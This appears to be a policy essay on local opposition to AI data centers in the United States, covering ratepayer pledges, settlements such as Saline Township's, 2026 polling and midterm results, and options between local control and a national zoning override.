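A township can't negotiate electric rates for a whole region, so companies have made broader promises about bills. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, and not to ask towns for lower property taxes. The White House has promoted a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, meant to keep households from paying for data centers. Before a July event, Rowe (2026) reported in *WATCH LIVE* that Trump was likely to announce that 23 governors had signed the pledge.

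Households can't enforce a pledge in court, so it becomes useful when regulators write it into a utility's rates or a data center's contract. The ratepayer bill that the House passed in September would not force state regulators to do so. Datoc and Green (2026), in *House bill would shield consumers from energy costs tied to data centers*, report that lawmakers in both parties had faced voters' anger over utility bills. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the permitting law that Trump signed on December 3, 2026, is firmer. Edwards reported that it directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their power and grid upgrades.

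Wisconsin already has a binding rule for a related risk. If a utility builds power plants for a data center whose owner then goes bankrupt, other customers may have to pay for them. State regulators therefore set credit standards for data center companies, which protect customers without relying on a company's good intentions. Oracle sued over the standards but dropped the case in August (Kiefer 2026, *Oracle Drops Lawsuit Opposing Wisconsin Data Center Credit Rules*).

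Maryland has tried to improve the steps that come before negotiation. In September 2026, Governor Wes Moore ordered a standardized review of data centers, a task force and a public dashboard, according to CBS News' *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy*. If the dashboard lists projects early enough, it could help prevent the kind of late announcements that angered residents in places like Harwood, North Dakota. It is too soon to know whether the order has changed any project or calmed any opposition.

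### Do payments win over residents or only officials?

The deals differ most in who negotiated them and whether anyone can enforce them.

| Deal | Who negotiated | Openness | Enforceable limits | Who benefits | Opposition afterward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 moratoria agreement | Local officials and industry groups | Closed talks, public text | None | Towns and carriers | Industry dropped its petition |
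| San José, 2018 | City and three companies | Sent to the council for approval | Contracts for pole use | Households without good internet | Unclear |
| Saline Township, 2025 | Lawyers for both sides | Closed sessions, disputed vote | Court judgment on noise, water and size | Township, fire departments, some neighbors | Continued |
| Los Angeles, 2001 | Residents' groups and developer | Public text | Contract | Local workers and tenants | Signers agreed to stop |
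| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Politicians and companies | Public | None by itself | Electricity customers, if companies comply | Continued |

Critics object that payments win over officials but not residents. The Saline deal partly supports them, since its money goes to public funds and fire departments while people a few hundred yards away get the construction traffic and noise. The Saline Post's *Embattled Saline Township Board on the Data Center* reports that one of those neighbors, Josh Lebaron, told the board the company would break its promises on water. Residents who expect that will not value the promises, even if they are well drafted.

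Defenders can reply that the officials were not bought, because Saline's board first refused the project and then settled because it feared losing. Money for a fire department benefits residents, and limits on noise and wells help the nearest neighbors most. Payment doesn't always cause resentment either. It reduced acceptance in a Swiss survey about nuclear waste, but American wind farm neighbors who received compensation were slightly more positive than others. Protests at a meeting can't show what the rest of the township thinks, and nobody appears to have surveyed Saline's residents before and after the settlement.

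The reply is convincing about the officials' motives and the value of the limits, but less so about consent, because a resident can benefit from a settlement and still believe the developer forced it on the town. Sarah Mills of the University of Michigan told Bridge Michigan that the state's zoning system usually brings residents in after a developer has designed a project and applied. She advises local governments to get specific commitments on jobs, taxes and other benefits in writing. That would make a deal easier to enforce, but residents would have more influence if they could propose terms before the company bought the land and hired its lawyers.

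## Would a national override help or harm the consent that AI governance needs?

A national override would probably get more data centers built, but it could also reduce the trust Congress needs to make lasting rules for AI. The evidence for this loss of trust is indirect. In 2026, opposition to data centers grew sharply while Americans' views of AI and their demand for regulation hardly changed, so anger about a data center does not automatically become anger about AI law. An override could connect the two, because Congress would be overruling towns while asking their residents to trust it with AI.

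### Consent to a building, to AI and to its regulators

AI governance is durable if its rules survive a change of government and if companies and citizens obey them. Three kinds of public consent could affect its durability: acceptance of a nearby data center, of AI itself, and of the right of Congress or a regulator to make rules for AI. Durability depends most directly on the third. Someone who dislikes both chatbots and data centers can still want Congress to require safety tests.

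The best evidence on whether these kinds of consent move together is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Opposition to data centers in people's own area rose from 49 percent in the spring to 61 percent in the summer. Over the same months, about 40 percent continued to expect AI to harm the country, and about two-thirds continued to say government had done too little to regulate it. Heavy users of AI were much less likely than nonusers to expect this harm (29 versus 54 percent), but they opposed local data centers almost as often (60 versus 64 percent).

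Other polls show a closer connection between views of AI and views of data centers. Henson (2026), in *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI*, found that rural Texans were more likely than urban ones to oppose a local data center (62 versus 45 percent) and to expect AI to hurt the economy (55 versus 36 percent). The advisory firm Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters and found that their views of data centers closely tracked their views of AI (RCPmag, 2026). These results are consistent with Annenberg's. People who are wary of AI tend to dislike data centers too, but something else, perhaps electric bills, pushed opposition up in 2026.

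Many people also want AI development to continue but don't want a data center near their home. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55 percent of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, but only 29 percent would support a data center within 10 miles of home.

Rules for AI might make a data center easier to accept. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) describes a June poll of 1,007 likely voters. Fifty-seven percent would keep out a local data center with no AI-specific rules, and 21 percent would allow it. With safety guardrails attached, 38 percent were opposed and 47 percent in favor. The institute favors AI regulation, and respondents did not have to consider whether anyone would enforce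 the guardrails, so the real effect is probably smaller. But if there is an effect, a government that loses public trust in its AI rules will also find it harder to win acceptance for data centers.

These polls are weak evidence of trust in the rule-makers. The two-thirds who want more regulation may not trust the agency that would write it. For decades, campaigners against cell towers have wanted stricter federal limits while distrusting the FCC, which sets them.

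### What did the midterms change?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, and analysts disagree about how much data centers contributed. In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relies partly on that figure. But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1 percent named AI as the reason for their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

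Question wording explains much of this gap. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes an experiment in a survey that OpenAI paid for. The pollster asked half the sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33 percent said yes. Lundry concludes that voters were angry about the cost of living, and that data centers were the part of it they could see and vote against.

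After the 2026 midterms, strong AI law looks more likely and broad preemption less likely. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, agrees that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, but expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 with tough safety standards, mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models, and narrower preemption of state law than an existing House bill proposes. President Trump would still have to sign it. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts hearings and subpoenas from January, with AI at the top of the agenda. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, reports that the results upended Republican plans to preempt state AI laws.

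These forecasts date from the two weeks after an election, and none is specifically about siting. An override of local zoning could return as part of a bargain in which the industry accepts safety rules in exchange for easier permits.

### How much is a data center like an antenna?

Data centers differ from antennas in ways that affect consent, so it isn't reassuring that the cell tower rules have lasted thirty years without a national revolt.

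| Feature | Antenna | Large AI data center |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | From a box on a street pole to a tower of 200 feet or so | Often hundreds of acres |
| Number of US sites | About 450,000 | A few thousand data centers of all kinds, of which the largest are a small share |
| Do neighbors use it? | Yes, it carries their own calls | Many use AI, but a distant data center can serve them as well |
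| Effect on electric bills | Negligible | Can raise them if other customers pay for new lines and power plants |
| Water | Almost none | Ranges from very little to a great deal, depending on the cooling system |
| Would another site do? | Usually only one nearby | Often, even in another state, if it has enough power |

The biggest difference between antennas and data centers is where they have to be built. A carrier has to put an antenna close to the people it serves, so a town that refuses one mostly harms its own residents and visitors. Courts could therefore ask whether a refusal left a gap in coverage. Refusing a data center leaves no local gap, because residents' chatbots work just as well when the data center is in the next state. An override modeled on the 1996 law would need a different test, and a national shortage of computing is much harder to attribute to one town's refusal.

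Neighbors also have less reason to tolerate a data center. Mills reports that when Buchanan's focus groups heard that data centers support GPS and Netflix, some participants replied that those already worked fine. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports that 49 percent of survey respondents said they would rather leave nearby land undeveloped, even if a data center were its only viable use.

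In most of these ways, a data center is closer to a gas terminal or a nuclear waste repository than to a cell tower. But unlike a repository, it is privately funded and quick to build, so opponents have less time to stop it.

### The case for an override

Supporters of a national override argue that a data center's noise, traffic and power lines burden one community, while cheaper computing and faster economic growth benefit the whole country. If enough towns refuse, everyone loses those benefits. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of planned US expansion. Scott Segal of Bracewell, a law firm, told Bloomberg Law that data centers were "too important" for the country not to build them.

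That argument assumes the rest of the country wants what the town refuses. This was largely true of phone service but is doubtful for data centers. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans oppose building new data centers anywhere in the United States. A Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters fits the argument better, since 65 percent opposed a data center in their own town while respondents split 40–40 on data centers nationally. Even in that poll, supporters of data centers nationally were not a majority.

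Supporters also worry about holdouts, the owners or towns whose agreement a project needs and who can demand far more than would make up for the harm they would suffer. A pipeline crosses thousands of properties and is useless with a gap in the middle, so its builder has a strong claim to federal help. A data center developer can usually negotiate with several towns at once. It loses some bargaining power once it has paid for land and a grid connection, but it can get the town's permission before paying. Holdouts are a much worse problem for the power lines that serve data centers, and Congress has already expanded federal authority over those lines.

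National security is the strongest argument for an override. If American towns refuse data centers, companies may build them abroad, where Washington has less control over who uses the computers and what leaves the data center. The political network Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, mainly fights state AI laws. Its backers believe regulation helps China and one federal law should preempt the states, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*. The same reasoning could apply to zoning. Overcash goes further and urges Trump to quickly use existing powers against state moratoria.

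Much commercial computing has no particular security value, though, so this argument supports a narrow override at most. The government could put the most sensitive systems on military bases and Energy Department sites. If those sites ran short of power or space, Congress would have a good case for overriding local refusals of a few named projects. Each override should come with a public finding that explains why the project was needed.

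People may also come to accept projects they once fought. Trump implied as much in August when he said that communities without data centers would end up "backwards and poor". Opposition to most pipelines faded after construction, and most people who live near American wind farms say they like them. But the wind farm finding covers only completed projects, and in Ontario, where the province overruled towns, the governing party lost more votes over turbines once they were running. If a data center raised electric bills, residents would also be reminded of it every month.

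### The case against an override

Opponents object first that residents would lose their say. AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* asks Congress to keep permits under state and local control and to bar the president from using emergency powers against zoning laws. Many voters share the underlying complaint. Lundry reports that in the OpenAI-funded survey, 28 percent said politicians not listening had affected their vote, and 23 percent cited the data centers themselves.

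The best reply is that a town's vote excludes everyone outside it, and that Congress answers to voters too. The November results suggest that many people care more about stopping data centers than about who decides. By Lundry's count, the side favoring limits averaged 81 percent in advisory votes on whether residents wanted data centers, but only 51 percent in votes on general rules about process, such as requiring a public vote on big developments. This is weak evidence, since there were only five such rules and they also applied to other kinds of building, but it is a reason not to treat every vote against a data center as a vote for local democracy.

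An override could also make people distrust federal AI rules. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that Trump's order against state AI laws already defies voters in both red and blue states. A siting override would be far more visible than that order. A resident might first encounter federal AI policy when Washington approves a data center the town had refused, and later hear from the same government that the models running there are safe. Cell towers are a small precedent, since a minority of people still distrust the FCC's radiation limits.

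Annenberg's figures are the strongest evidence against this fear. Opposition to data centers rose 12 points, while demand for AI regulation did not change. But local governments could still refuse data centers when Annenberg surveyed people, so residents had no federal override to resent. The risk to AI rules is plausible, but its size is unknown. Researchers could measure it by asking residents about both the data center and the federal AI regulator before and after any override.

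The next majority might repeal an override. Ontario repealed its own after nine years. An American override would have few natural supporters, because in the CBS News exit poll 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. Republicans have sponsored the main bills protecting local zoning, and Democrats are about to control Congress.

Developers might not mind a repeal, since their buildings would already be built. A repeal would matter more for AI governance if Congress had put the override and the safety rules in one law. Members who opposed the override would then have a reason to reopen the whole law, including rules that most voters supported. Separate laws would protect the safety rules better, but they would rule out the bargain that might get both through Congress.

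### Will competition among states do the job?

Christian Britschgi, who writes about land use for the libertarian magazine Reason, argued in September that federalism, rather than preemption, was the best hope for data centers. When some states refuse them, others can take the investment and tax revenue without Washington overruling anyone. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, made a compatible point in Newsweek's webinar after the election, saying that some parts of the country were looking for economic development and that a national ban would be a mistake.

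Competition works only while enough states with spare electricity remain willing, and Britschgi himself notes that governors who once courted data centers are now restricting them. Projects may also end up in the communities least able to resist, which Senator Heinrich warned about in the case of moratoria. But an override that forced projects on reluctant towns would hardly help those communities. Unless developers run out of willing places with enough electricity, competition harms consent less than an override would.

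### Is local refusal a useful brake on AI?

Some opponents want local refusals to slow AI itself. Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez would stop new data centers nationwide until Congress passes safeguards. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* treats rules for AI and rules for data centers as parts of the same effort to protect the public. For residents who think AI is moving faster than the law, a zoning vote is one of the few controls they can use directly.

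Local refusal is a crude control, though. A town council knows how loud a data center will be but not what the models inside can do, and its refusal may stop a hospital's records system as easily as a dangerous model. The journalist Casey Newton points out that labs can move data centers to other states, other countries "or even into space", according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Many refusals at once could raise costs and delay some projects, but their greater effect is probably political, because companies that need sites have a reason to accept federal AI rules. A broad override would remove much of that pressure.

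### Four designs between local control and full override

Congress could set deadlines without forcing approval, as the FCC did for cell towers in 2009. A deadline would speed up slow offices, but a council that opposes a project could still refuse it on the last day, so the law would probably add few sites. It would also provoke little anger, unless it canceled moratoria that residents had just voted for. In November the side favoring local pauses won an average of 74 percent of the vote. Rural counties with one planner would need help with technical reviews, or they might refuse projects just because they ran out of time.

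A stronger design would allow an override only after a good-faith process. The developer would have to publish its plans early, share its power and water figures, and negotiate with the town before it could appeal to a federal body. This would probably leave fewer residents feeling deceived. Openness was the best predictor of perceived fairness among wind farm neighbors. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about data centers, cites research on data-sharing projects in which backlash was more likely when communities learned too late that a company was involved. The design would not satisfy most opponents, since experiments show that people care more about the result than the procedure. If the federal body approved nearly everything, residents would soon see the process as a formality, as they might in Michigan. There would also be years of litigation over what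 "good faith" means.

Congress could set minimum national protections and leave local governments free to be stricter. It could limit noise and water use, require early disclosure and make data centers pay their own power costs. These measures fit the concerns people report. Higher electric bills ranked first in the OpenAI-funded survey, at 23 percent, and the permitting law of December 2026 has begun to address them. Jonathan Davidson, a lawyer quoted in WilmerHale's *Data Centers and the 2026 Midterms* (2026), expected some officials to move from blanket moratoria to tailored conditions after the elections, and national standards would give them a starting point. Of the four designs, this one is the most likely to increase acceptance, and it would protect towns too weak to bargain. It would not guarantee approval of any site, and residents would have to see the limits enforced before they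 trusted them.

A state appeal body would let developers challenge a local refusal before officials who represent more than one town and know the region better than Congress does. New York and Michigan have kept similar systems for wind and solar farms despite lawsuits. The design works only if the state government wants the projects. Reason makes the comparison with housing, where states have often overruled towns to get more homes built. States and towns are instead tightening the rules on data centers together.

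Such a body might earn more trust if residents could appeal too. In Harwood and Marana, the local government sided with the developer, so an appeal open only to developers would not have helped residents. If both sides could appeal, a state could overturn a council that ignored its residents as well as one that refused a sound project. This would slow some approvals, so developers would probably oppose it, and it remains untested for large data centers.
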